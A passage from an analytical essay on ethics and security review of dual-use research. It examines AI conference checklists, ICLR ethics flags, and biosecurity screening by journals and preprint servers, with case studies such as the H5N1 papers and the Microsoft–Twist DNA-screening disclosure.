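These figures are weak evidence that the checklist caused the drop. NeurIPS changed the page limit at the same time, and an author short of space will usually cut a paragraph on harms before a result. NeurIPS also stopped asking about benefits, so a shorter statement could contain just as much about harm. The 33% may be too low, because the search relied on a few phrases and would have missed discussions of misuse that used other wording. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion, but that sample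 is too small to rule out many misses.

A randomised trial would give much better evidence. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process. It could give half its authors a free-text question about misuse and the other half a checklist, keep the page limit the same, and have independent readers compare the answers.

Barnett and colleagues object to checklists for a different reason. They call the NeurIPS version long and tedious, complain that it "does not reach the readers of these papers", and think it makes researchers see ethics as bureaucracy. They want to give every author a separate page for an ethics statement. EMNLP does publish its checklists, and NeurIPS authors sometimes leave theirs in the public version of the paper, but they come after the references and any appendices, where few people will look.

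Keeping an answer from readers can even help in dual-use research, because a team could then tell reviewers about a danger that would be an information hazard if published. EMNLP's policy of publishing every checklist would rule this out.

The case for checklists is that they take less time and authors cannot overlook a question. Mandates do get authors to include something. *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports that after two language-technology conferences made a limitations section compulsory, only 0.6% of some 16,000 papers lacked one. With a checklist, an author who has never considered misuse will at least read the question, which ICML's ready-made wording does not ensure. But the EMNLP results show that this can achieve little when authors can answer "N/A" without justification. The NeurIPS rule that authors must justify even an "N/A" is better, though it is still easy to write a sentence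 without much thought.

Authors also have a reason to give the answer that looks best. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but authors who notice the pattern will be tempted to tick "yes". Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

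Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations and closer scrutiny of answers about risk. A minimum length might have worked in 2020, but a language model can now produce 200 plausible words on the risks of any paper in seconds, and developers have already built a tool that drafts checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes how NeurIPS itself tested a language model as a checklist assistant in 2024. Such tools may remind authors of dangers they would have missed, but they also let authors submit a good answer without thinking about it. Closer scrutiny is therefore the more useful recommendation, because a reviewer can ask what the authors did about a risk, and they can't answer that with good writing alone.

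## Whether ethics review changes the research

Authors can satisfy a reviewer's question about a risk without making the research any safer, so judging the effect of ethics review requires following what happened to the project. In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues at MIT and Harvard used ICLR's public archive of submissions and reviews to follow projects that had received an ethics flag.

The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with about 185,000 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of those 1,857 to see what authors did once the original reviewers had no further say.

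Authors often change a paper's title, scope or list of co-authors before resubmitting it, so the team searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, by title variants, surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. The search returned 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read both papers in each pair, and confirmed that 446 pairs came from the same project.

For each pair, they located the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned the resubmission to one of five categories.

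| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording: limitations, claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures: consent, oversight, access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods: data, models, evaluations or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, authors either did nothing about the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 76 cases (17%), they made a substantive change. Some removed identifying details from their data or restricted access to it, and others obtained consent, went to a review board or added safety evaluations. Most of the 76 changed both methods and procedures.

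Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been hard to classify, such as a new paragraph about restricted access, which might describe a real change of plan or only a change of tone.

### How much the 17% can show

The biggest problem is that the team could not trace 1,411 of the 1,857 projects. If none of those changed, the share with a substantive change is 76 out of 1,857, or about 4%. If all of them changed, or their authors dropped them because of the flag, the share is 1,487 out of 1,857, or about 80%. This range leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, which the team did not follow. Including them would widen the range to between 3% and 85%.

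Neither extreme is plausible. For half of the 1,857 projects to have changed, about 60% of the untraced ones would have had to change or end because of the flag. That seems unlikely, because ICLR rejects most papers whether or not anyone flags them, and authors abandon projects for many other reasons. But the true share could well be above 17%, because the search relied on similar titles, authors and abstracts, and so was more likely to miss projects that their authors had thoroughly redesigned.

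Researchers sometimes drop work because of possible harm. Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 academic computer scientists for *That's important, but*, and three had abandoned a project or an idea over its unintended consequences. One of the three, a doctoral student, recalled an adviser turning down an idea because it could have harmful uses, the kind of decision that never appears in a conference's records.

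*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a report by the conference's organisers, gives weak evidence of the same thing. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged submissions, compared with 20% of all submissions. However, some reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them, so authors may have been responding to bad reviews in general.

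Some flags are also mistaken, and in those cases the research should be left alone. In 2021, NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. When both submitted reports, they agreed that the paper had no ethical issue in about 35% of cases. If ICLR's flags were wrong equally often, and none of the 76 changes followed a mistaken flag, about 26% of justified flags would have led to a change.

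Nishi and colleagues also did not compare the flagged papers with unflagged ones. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and some of the 76 would have changed their data or tests without being flagged. One author they interviewed had recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, yet described the reviewers' central criticism as "really about my presentation".

A researcher could study whether ethics review changes the research by tracing flagged papers and unflagged papers that raise much the same concerns, then comparing the two groups. Such unflagged papers should be easy to find, because reviewers flag inconsistently. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

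Timing is a smaller problem. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 date from 2026, which gave many of those projects only a few months to reappear before the study came out. The study also covers only one conference. Samples from NeurIPS and ICML could be skewed, because both publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, and authors who agree may be unusually comfortable with scrutiny.

The study therefore supports the claim that when a flagged project reappears in recognisable form, the researchers have usually not changed the part that worried the reviewer. This is a narrower claim than "ethics review does not work". Because some of the 76 projects that changed would have done so anyway, 17% probably overestimates the flag's effect on these 446 projects.

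### Concessions that disappear

Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 projects, chosen to cover different concerns and outcomes. The research seemed to have changed in 11 projects and seemed unchanged in eight. In the other six, the authors were already following the relevant practice. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but an unreported number of these concessions were missing from the later version.

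They attribute this to incentives. During the discussion period, reviewers can raise their scores, so an author gains by agreeing with them. After a rejection, those reviewers have no more influence. The next conference appoints new ones, who may never hear of the flag and may not notice the problem themselves. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five original reviewers had flagged the problem.

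According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. If authors can get a better score by persisting, they have little need to convince reviewers that they will change the research.

Authors also drop promises after their papers are accepted. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to extract almost 85,000 promises from authors' replies to ICLR reviewers in 2025 and check them against the final papers. About 24% of the promises were missing. Discussions of limitations or broader impacts made up about a sixth of the missing promises, although they are among the easiest to add. These figures are rough, since human checkers accepted only 73% of the reference answers that other people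 had given. Still, they suggest that authors drop promises when nobody checks, not only when their papers are rejected.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews, although the discussion was still open. The reviews arrived late, but authors trying to win over every reviewer would presumably have answered more of them.

The interviews add little on this point. Three of the 25 invited researchers took part, and their published remarks are mostly about how they see peer review. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. All three had revised their papers but did not treat the reviews as a reason to do different research. This suggests that some of the concessions are missing simply because the authors never agreed with the criticism.

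### Making a flag last longer

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would tell the new conference, in confidence, what kind of concern a reviewer had raised and whether they had changed the research or disputed the point. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the disclosure. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier review or where it took place.

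The secrecy is meant to protect authors. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 inexperienced reviewers assessed 19 papers, to test whether knowing about an earlier rejection would bias them. Reviewers who knew of a rejection gave lower scores, and the bias was largest in their ratings of quality. Authors who expected similar bias would have a strong reason to hide an ethics flag.

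Authors who resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere could hide an earlier ethics flag even if asked to disclose it, since most conferences do not publish rejected papers and the new venue would have no way to check. Conferences could solve this by sharing records of flags, though this would reduce confidentiality. Disclosure would also pass on mistaken flags, so authors need a way to dispute them.

The team also suggests that authors submit a short ethics plan before the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data. This addresses the main weakness of conference review, but it would be a lot of work for a conference like ICLR, which received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 (ICLR, 2026). Demand for early review is also uncertain. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 computer-security researchers about ethics at their conferences.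 Three junior researchers wanted to consult ethics committees earlier, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two interviewees recalled an earlier advice service that had closed because so few people used it. An optional service mostly attracts people who already suspect a problem, so early review would probably have to be compulsory.

Their third suggestion is to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors dismiss criticism that they think comes from a misunderstanding. Chen and Gurevych suggest a cheaper step, turning authors' promises into a checklist that they must complete before publication, and estimate the computing cost at about three cents a paper. The checklist would help with accepted papers, but not with those that authors take elsewhere.

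### What happens to accepted papers

Conferences have more power over papers they want to publish, because they can withhold publication until the authors comply. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The ethics reviewers often asked only for a fuller discussion of the problem, but in other cases they wanted new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the data or code.

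The organisers made acceptance conditional for eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the deadline for final versions. They might have accepted it if the ethics review had happened earlier. Bengio, Raji and colleagues write that other authors made significant improvements after ethics review, but do not say how many.

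Reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers at NAACL 2021, a language-technology conference, according to *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021). The organisers accepted seven of them conditionally, then published six and rejected one. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions involved clarifying how the researchers had treated human subjects or what a review board had approved. Even binding conditions may therefore change only how a paper describes the research.

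Of the 15 conditional papers, 14 met their conditions, which is far better than the 17% for rejected papers at ICLR, though the numbers are small. The comparison is unfair in one way, since a paper close to acceptance has highly motivated authors and conditions that somebody thought achievable. But that is also why a conference would want to use conditions. They are specific, somebody checks them, and the authors lose something if they do nothing.

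Later reports contain less about outcomes. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes 31 papers with confirmed ethical issues in the datasets and benchmarks track. The ethics chairs considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but the track's own chairs made the final decision.

NeurIPS (2023) gives only the number of flags and the reasons for them. Reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before. The organisers took trends like this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, though the rate would also fall if reviewers were paying less attention. The 2025 report by the programme chairs has no figures on ethics review. NeurIPS could, with little effort, publish what reviewers asked for and what authors did in response, which would be more informative than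 another count of flags.

### Why concern seldom leads to action

All 20 researchers interviewed for *That's important, but* agreed that considering unintended consequences was important, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They mostly thought about harm when a grant application, review board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

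Several researchers thought considering harm was somebody else's job. Some relied on their institutional review board to catch harms to society, which US boards are not allowed to consider. Doctoral students assumed their advisers had already thought about harm, while some professors assumed ethics courses had prepared the students. Others believed their good intentions made their work safe, or that nobody would bother to misuse it. One language researcher said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

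Even researchers who accepted responsibility did not know how to act on it. One junior professor felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". None of the interviewees used existing tools for thinking through a technology's effects, such as sets of prompt cards. Stopping to think about those effects also slowed them down in a career that rewards frequent publication.

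Direct experience had more effect. Eighteen of the 20 had seen unintended consequences from their own research, and 13 of those said this had influenced later decisions. Some adjusted a project or changed direction, and others brought in experts. One switched topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the research. These accounts are self-reported, but they are more specific than a general claim to care about ethics. They also suggest that researchers won't change their work until they see a plausible harm in it.

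Industry researchers have further reasons to hold back. Many of those Deng and colleagues interviewed thought their work affected society only once it became part of a product, so they left those effects to product teams. But product teams did not always tell them whether or how they would use the research. One junior researcher worried about misuse of a face-swapping program, especially by users under 18, but stayed quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer". Another said layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns with their managers.

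All but two of the 25 people confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of human subjects. Sixteen said they started thinking about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close.

Academics described using mostly informal help, from an adviser, a lab meeting, or a conversation at an ethics workshop. They wanted clearer guidelines, good examples to follow, and a collection of past cases of research causing harm. Two had discovered harmful effects after publishing but could not simply add a warning, because they would have had to retract the paper or add substantial new work.

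Deng and colleagues developed a template of 16 questions about who might use or be affected by a project, what could go wrong, and what to do about it. They tested it on 15 research interns at one technology company, who spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider negative effects. One intern, who was building technology for blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm, but then found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

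Participants rated the template higher for revealing problems than for reducing harm, and eight of the 15 did not agree that they would use it again, partly because it was long. The test lasted a week and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anyone's research became safer.

Having a reader with authority may matter more than the form. An expert who took part in the design said that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers knew managers and some executives would read them. One team in Stanford's ethics review said much the same about its panel.

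### What carries over to dual-use research

The reasons for inaction probably apply to biology too. Deng and colleagues interviewed one computational biologist, who could think of only one harm that might come from the biologist's own research, that somebody might use it to make biological weapons. The biologist saw no need to worry about this, because such weapons are hard to build and the government would notice. While working through the template, the biologist identified ways that people could misuse the research by accident, and agreed that these were worth assessing. This is only one interview, but the biologist showed two familiar habits, leaving misuse to the authorities and noticing a problem only when prompted.

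The 17% figure should not be applied to drug discovery. Nishi and colleagues do not report separate results for biology or for deliberate misuse, and only four of their 25 review histories involved harmful applications. Many ethics flags concern privacy, fairness or the treatment of participants, and a team can often fix these problems without giving up its main result. But a toxicity model's dangerous ability may be the main result. Removing it could mean retraining the model and publishing a weaker paper, so I expect even fewer changes to methods.

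Changes to release might be more common, because they are still possible once a model is finished, but they would be harder to study. Removing a dangerous detail from a paper could be a real safeguard, but someone comparing two versions of the paper might count it as only a change of wording.

Dual-use papers may also escape ethics review. NeurIPS's categories for flagging papers in 2021 and 2023 had no separate entry for weapons. To find papers that reviewers had missed in 2021, the organisers searched for withdrawn datasets, surveillance, and the generation of faces or voices. Those searches would not have found a paper on a model that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous.

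Computer security resembles dual-use AI research more closely than most AI research does, because its researchers regularly publish knowledge that helps attackers. Their established practice is to tell a manufacturer about a flaw before making it public. Researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said that authors who have skipped this step can often still take it while their paper is under review. Reviewers can therefore ask for a specific action and check whether the authors took it.

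Even so, the security conferences have some of the same problems. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, and two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write theirs. But another said the rule had made them think about ethics more than any other conference had, and that they now used that thinking as a starting point for new papers.

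A reviewer of a toxicity model has no equivalent practice, because there is no manufacturer to warn and no patch for a new poison. The reviewer would have to ask the authors for something else, such as an outside test of what the model adds to existing tools, or managed access. A conference could then make acceptance conditional on meeting the reviewer's request, as NeurIPS did for eight papers in 2021.

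## Security review by journals and preprint servers

Life-science journals have screened manuscripts for misuse since 2003, long before AI conferences began asking about ethics. The practice began after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, when some scientists feared that the government would restrict publication if they did not act themselves. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that 32 editors, mostly of American journals, formed the Journal Editors and Authors Group and agreed on voluntary guidelines. The group accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, in which case "the paper should be modified, or not be published." It left each editor to weigh the harms against the benefits, and Rappert found that journals and funders explained little in public about how they did this.

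### How a journal handles a risky manuscript

Journals usually ask authors first about security risks. *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ask them to identify work that might be dual-use research of concern (DURC), and warn that security experts may comment on it, according to *Science Editor*, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors. Springer Nature, which publishes the Nature Portfolio journals, tells authors to watch for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Where regulations exist, authors must disclose whether the study is subject to review as DURC. If it is, they name the authority that approved the study and give a reference number.

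An editor can check a reference number, but authors have one only if an authority was responsible for reviewing their project. No US dual-use policy covered the toxic-molecule experiment, so its authors could have answered a journal's questions truthfully without disclosing anything.

Between 2017 and 2019, several journals tried a reporting form with a free-text box where authors described any dual-use oversight. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise the form for not recording how anyone had assessed the risk.

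Editors and peer reviewers make the next check. Review forms at the American Society for Microbiology's journals have checkboxes that reviewers can tick to alert the editor to a security concern. A committee of experts from different fields then discusses the paper. At *Science*, editors usually consult several experts on a borderline case. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that editors also consider geopolitics when they choose reviewers, to avoid sending dangerous results to someone with links to a hostile state.

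The editor can then publish the paper unchanged, remove harmful details, publish it with a commentary, or refuse it. Kenneth Oye of MIT described two cases to the workshop. The first was a manuscript submitted to *Science* on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The editor had no specific policy to follow, so she consulted experts, including federal law enforcement, and published less information than the authors had submitted. In the second case, an editor at *Nature* decided not to limit a paper on making opiates in yeast. Oye thinks this sort of conversation works reasonably well if both the editor and the authors are trustworthy. Vinson was less satisfied, saying that "as journals, we don't really have a good general solution".

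Many journals have no procedure for security review. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey from around 2010 of 400 randomly selected life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, written after the Covid-19 pandemic began, reports that journals with a written policy were still in the minority. In September 2025, the World Health Organization met with large publishers, other editors and a preprint publisher. Its *Governance of dual-use research* reports that the publishers and editors defined dual-use research differently and needed more expertise in emerging fields such as AI.

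### The bird-flu papers

The best-known test of the 2003 guidelines came in 2011, when the two laboratories that had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets submitted their papers. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government.

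In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board would accept publication only if the authors removed the information others needed to repeat the experiments. It did not think the possible benefits, such as better vaccines or monitoring of wild birds, justified the risk. Forty flu researchers stopped such work for a year while the argument continued. In February 2012 participants at an international meeting at the World Health Organization heard further unpublished details and favoured full publication. After the authors revised their manuscripts, the board recommended publication, and both papers appeared that year.

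The board had wanted the missing details to go only to people with a proven need for them, but nobody could decide who those people were. One of the laboratories was Dutch and the journals had readers everywhere, so no authority was both able and willing to take on the job, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Since 1985 the American government had also treated the results of basic research as either open or classified, with no category for limited sharing. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* points out that it was impractical to classify work that scientists had already done in the open.

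Scientists still disagree about whether full publication was right. Michael Imperiale, who was on the board, told the National Academies workshop that journals, authors and the National Institutes of Health had not heeded the board's first recommendation. At the same workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University stressed the drawbacks of restrictions. H5N1 now circulates in birds and cows, and she believes scientists know less about it than they should because it has been so hard to study.

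### What journals have flagged

After ASM adopted the 2003 guidelines, its journals sent three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions and rejected none of them for that reason. Rappert, who collected these counts, found the same pattern among funders. The Wellcome Trust flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific merit.

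The two publishers therefore flagged roughly two and four manuscripts in every 10,000, respectively. No large publisher appears to have released a more recent count. Imperiale said in 2025 that ASM's committee had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. Papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and synthesising horsepox were also published after editors or advisory bodies had considered the danger.

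A committee that does its job well could go years without rejecting a paper if dangerous papers are rare and authors are willing to cut the worst details. But a committee could also reject nothing because editors and reviewers overlooked most of the danger. Imperiale's doubts about security review at the publication stage support the second explanation. However, journals report even less about the papers they did not flag than about those they did, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

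Sharma and colleagues used software to look for what human screening might miss. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A keyword search for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms found 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored each of the latest 1,000 of these three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion.

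If the model had flagged the other keyword matches at the same rate, the total would be about 550 preprints, or 1% of the collection. That is more than 25 times the share that the Nature Publishing Group flagged. But the criteria were much broader, and only 114 of the 232 papers met a criterion based on DURC. In a separate test, the model also flagged a 2026 preprint on how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, a normal subject for public health research.

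The scores were also unstable. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers again, its two sets of scores did not agree well enough to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the 17 criteria. A second model gave the keyword matches an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A current model might be more consistent than these older ones, but its flags could still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale check by human experts, so the 1% shows only how much one model will flag and can't be used to estimate how much dangerous research is on bioRxiv.

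### Preprint servers

Security review by a journal has little effect if the authors have already posted the paper elsewhere. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* warns that preprints undermine any strategy that relies on checking papers at publication. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that some developers of biological AI tools skip both journals and preprint servers and post their results on their own websites.

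BioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, screen submissions for dangerous material. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press described a review that escalates with the apparent risk, much like ASM's. Most papers pass quickly, and only those that worry the first screeners go to people with more expertise. Sever said the servers need more resources for this, and that "we need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about".

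Scale is a bigger problem for arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. It receives about 20,000 papers a month, while the collection that Sharma and colleagues assembled from bioRxiv averages about 2,200. ArXiv posts papers without peer review and uses AI to flag worrying ones. Steinn Sigurðsson, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University who works with arXiv, doubted that it had the resources of the large teams that may be searching the same papers for weaknesses to exploit. Many papers on AI methods for chemistry and biology appear on arXiv, and a screener with a background in physics or computing may not recognise a dangerous one.

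Preprint servers also can't take back a risky paper, because other people, archives and AI systems copy it as soon as it is online. As Sigurðsson put it, "the content is forever". Deleting a paper for security reasons can make matters worse, because people notice and ask why. He concluded that it is sometimes safer to leave a risky paper online. Springer Nature reserves the right to remove published content, but removal may mostly draw attention to it.

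### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which 10 are dangerous. Its screen catches eight of the 10, misses two, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. Of the roughly 508 flagged papers, only about one in 64 is dangerous.

If harmless papers outnumber dangerous ones by a thousand to one, a screen that classifies about 95% of papers correctly will still produce far more false alarms than real ones. With 10 dangerous papers among about 10,000, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms, so only one flag in 51 would be right even if the screen caught all 10. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would help much more, since it would leave 50 false alarms and make about one flag in seven right. The true share of dangerous papers may be lower than in this example, in which case even fewer flags would be right.

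A specialist who spent half a day on each of the 508 papers would need about 250 days, or a working year. A large publisher could afford that. ArXiv, with about 240,000 papers a year, would need about 24 such specialists, and few people have the right knowledge. Reviews would also delay hundreds of harmless papers. After 60 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may stop reading carefully and miss a dangerous paper.

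Universal impact statements would produce many false alarms if editors used them to screen papers. Liu and colleagues' sample suggests that about one in twenty papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2021 contained a statement that discussed malicious users. An editor who sent every such paper for security review would send about 500 of every 10,000, the same number as in the example. This screen would probably catch fewer than eight of the 10 dangerous papers, because authors who had not noticed the danger, like the team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals before 2020, would not have written about it.

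A better approach would begin with a few narrow questions, such as whether a manuscript describes a model that predicts severe toxicity. Suppose these questions reduce the 10,000 manuscripts to 500, including nine of the 10 dangerous ones. If the screen works as well on these 500 as on the full set, it will catch about seven dangerous papers and raise about 25 false alarms. In practice it would probably raise more, because harmless papers that resemble dangerous ones are the hardest to judge. GPT-4.1 flagged 23% of the papers that Sharma and colleagues had already selected by keyword.

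Narrow questions also have a drawback, because they can overlook unfamiliar risks. Nandi Leslie of RTX, a defence company, told the National Academies workshop that computer-security teams still prefer to look for known patterns of attack, partly because software that flags anything unusual raises so many false alarms. But a list of known patterns misses new kinds of attack. Similarly, a journal that asked only about pathogens in 2022 would have missed the toxic-molecule paper.

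False alarms matter much less if the purpose of requiring a statement from everyone is to make authors think. A chemist who spends ten minutes considering misuse and finds no risk has lost little time. Editors can therefore reasonably ask everyone for a statement, as long as they don't delay a paper because its statement mentions a risk.

### What followed the toxic-molecule paper

The better a dual-use impact statement explains how somebody could misuse the research, the more it helps a person who wants to do so. Even a statement without technical details can show such a person which of several thousand papers to read. If every journal published these statements in a standard place, anybody could search them for research described as dangerous.

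An honest impact statement can also connect findings that are harmless separately. A participant in the National Academies workshop gave the example of one study that explains how to get from A to B and a new one that explains how to get from B to C. An editor has to consider whether getting from A to C would be dangerous. If authors explained the connection publicly, readers would not have to work it out themselves, although AI systems that combine scattered information may increasingly make such connections anyway.

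Ekins told the National Academies workshop that the 2022 commentary went online by mistake, despite earlier reviews and efforts to censor it, and was free to read for a month. Government agencies, journalists and the public took notice. People who wanted to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, then contacted Ekins, and he refused to help them. He said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

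His account does not establish how many people approached him, how capable they were, or whether any of them later tried it without him. The article also drew attention to a danger that specialists had overlooked, and NeurIPS now recommends it to authors in its Code of Ethics. Visible benefits like these are hard to weigh against a harm that might never become public.

Redaction would have had limited value here, because much of the hazard was a simple idea. An editor can cut molecular structures or settings from a paper, but warning chemists that a drug-discovery program can be used to design toxic molecules also discloses the idea. If von Csefalvay was right that the field already knew this, specialists learned little from the article that they could misuse, but the publicity brought the idea to people outside the field, some of whom wrote to Ekins.

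### How Microsoft and Twist Bioscience released their study

Researchers at Microsoft and Twist Bioscience faced a similar problem in late 2023, when they found weaknesses in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They treated it like a computer security flaw. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop fixes. They made the problem public only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

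The researchers still had to decide how much to publish, because their methods could help an attacker even after the repairs. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. Reviewers of the draft report had disagreed just as widely. James Diggans of Twist told the National Academies workshop that such disagreements are hard to settle, because nobody can make a suspected weapon in a laboratory to test how well it works. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards, so that reviewers could at least tell what they disagreed about.

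*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want it must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the danger fades, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely. According to Microsoft Research, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard.

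Under this arrangement, an organisation decides who may see the details, which none was willing to do in 2012. It's less clear how many other researchers could copy it. Few university teams could fund an endowment or spend ten months on negotiations before publishing. The fixes were also possible only because a known group of companies ran the vulnerable software. A chemist who finds that a model can design poisons has no such group to warn, though IBBIS or a similar body could hold the model's sensitive outputs. Microsoft Research published its account four days after the paper, too early to report whether the committee approves the right people or responds quickly enough to be useful.

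### Public and confidential statements

A public statement lets other scientists challenge the authors' claims, and researchers in the field can learn from it which dangers to look for. Authors also have a reason to take it seriously, because a poor statement could embarrass them. But researchers doing the riskiest work have to leave out the most important facts, and readers can't tell whether a statement is vague on purpose or through carelessness.

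In a confidential statement, authors can name the dangerous capability and describe the tests they ran. Its value depends almost entirely on whether the editor, or someone the editor consults, understands it. Nobody else can tell whether the journal acted on it. If the journal rejects the paper, the authors can start again elsewhere with a milder version, as many do after a conference flags their paper on ethical grounds. Confidential material can also leak, as happened during the month of accidental open access in 2022.

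A journal could ask all authors a few narrow questions in confidence when they submit, and require those who answer "yes" to any of them to write a detailed statement for the editor and specialist reviewers. The published paper would contain a shorter statement covering risks that are already well known and any safeguards that are safe to describe. Similarly, readers can see from Springer Nature's reference number that an authority approved the research, but not what worried the authority. If only risky papers carried a notice of security review, the notice would identify them, so a journal could print the same notice on every paper.

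Journals could also publish how many manuscripts they screened, sent to experts, changed and refused each year. These totals would reveal nothing about any particular paper and would replace figures that are now nearly twenty years old. Preprint servers would need to ask the same questions before posting, because a confidential answer to a journal is of little use once the paper has been online for months.

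## Disclosure when companies and laboratories release models

Journals and preprint servers can question only developers who submit a paper to them. In May 2026 Biohub, a non-profit research organisation in California, announced a new family of protein models, which it described as "an open discovery engine" (Biohub, 2026). Biohub needed no editor's approval to let anyone download the models from public repositories and read the accompanying preprint on its own website.

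Researchers in industry have little incentive to publish in journals, as several participants told the National Academies workshop, and more freedom to decide what to release. Academics can post a finished model before they submit a paper. In either case, the developer is often the only one who decides whether to assess the risk of misuse and whether to disclose the result.

### How EvolutionaryScale assessed ESM3

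EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, launched ESM3 in 2024. The model learns from billions of proteins and can propose new ones. In its publication *ESM3*, the company promised to communicate the benefits and risks of its research, assess its models before public release, adopt safeguards, and keep governments and civil society informed.

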